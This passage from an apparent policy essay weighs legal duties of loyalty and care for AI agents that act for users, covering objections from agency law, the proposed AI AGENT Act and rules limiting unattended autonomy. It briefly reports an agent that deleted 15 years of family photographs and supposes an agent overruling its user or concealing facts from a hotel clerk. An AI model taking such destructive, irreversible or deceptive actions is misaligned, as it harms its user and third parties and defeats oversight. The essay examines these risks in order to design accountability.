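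Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He argues that a company takes on duties of care and loyalty when it designs an agent to seem like an attentive, knowledgeable adviser. That reasoning fits Carol's stand-in or a chatty travel assistant, but it applies less well to a plain program that pays bills. Delegation seems a better basis for these duties when an agent represents a user, because the user depends on the agent's honesty however humanlike it seems.

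Erickson answers three objections to a duty of loyalty. The first is that an AI is a tool, and nobody expects loyalty from a tool such as a hammer. He replies that hammers don't give personal advice about every part of someone's life, and that the companies can bear the duty instead of the software. The second is that the duty is unworkable, and he answers that medical offices and law firms already manage it. The third is that a loyal agent might overrule its user for the user's own good. Erickson thinks the agent should usually advise and leave the decision to the user, so Daniel's agent could warn him about the noisy road and then book the room.

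A harder objection is that several companies shape what an agent does. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that agency law assumes one principal and one agent, whereas trainers, hosts, app developers and users all influence an AI agent. It also argues that AI agents can't fulfill the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. Putting those duties on companies partly answers the second argument, but a court would still have to work out whether a bad booking came from the model, the harness or the user's own settings, which good logs would make easier.

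A duty of loyalty also covers only some of the failures. The agent that deleted 15 years of family photographs had no apparent conflict of interest, and nobody profited from its mistake. Cases like that need a duty of care, which Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* defines as using reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm to others. That duty could protect the hotel clerk as well as Daniel. A duty of loyalty to Daniel alone could make things worse for the clerk, for example if the agent kept quiet about Daniel's lapsed membership to save him money.

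Part of this proposal is already before the US Senate. Under the AI AGENT Act, agents would owe their users a duty of loyalty, according to a summary from Senator Warner's office (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the bill's fiduciary-style duties cover data use, privacy and cybersecurity, and that providers couldn't use their terms of service to make users waive them. Providers would register with the FTC and certify that they comply. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that a draft of the bill directed the government's standards institute to develop ways to verify an agent's authority but didn't require providers to use them. They doubt that private lawsuits would be enough, because users can't see when an agent steers them and each loss is usually small. They also want companies to report serious incidents to the FTC.

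### Restricting how much autonomy companies may sell

A fourth position is that if people don't watch and automatic checks sometimes fail, companies shouldn't sell agents that can take serious, irreversible actions unattended. A law could let agents do low-risk tasks freely, require confirmation for riskier ones, and list legal acts that nobody may delegate to software. OpenAI voluntarily set a limit of this kind for certain websites with its old watch mode. Such limits would also protect counterparts, who can't change an agent's settings or make its user careful.

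The burden would fall partly on the people who gain most from delegation. As Vogel acknowledges, an assistant can be transformative for someone with a disability, caring responsibilities or a demanding job, and that person may be the least able to confirm each step. More confirmations would also lead people to approve requests without reading them again. A limit on sales would have little effect on OpenClaw, which anyone can download and run.

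A narrower rule could require confirmation only when an action is both irreversible and likely to cause serious harm. Very few actions in Anthropic's sample of agent activity appeared irreversible, so confirmation requests could be rare. An agent that represents a user would need both conditions, because every email it sends is irreversible but most do no harm. Somebody would still have to decide which emails are likely to cause serious harm before the agent sends them.
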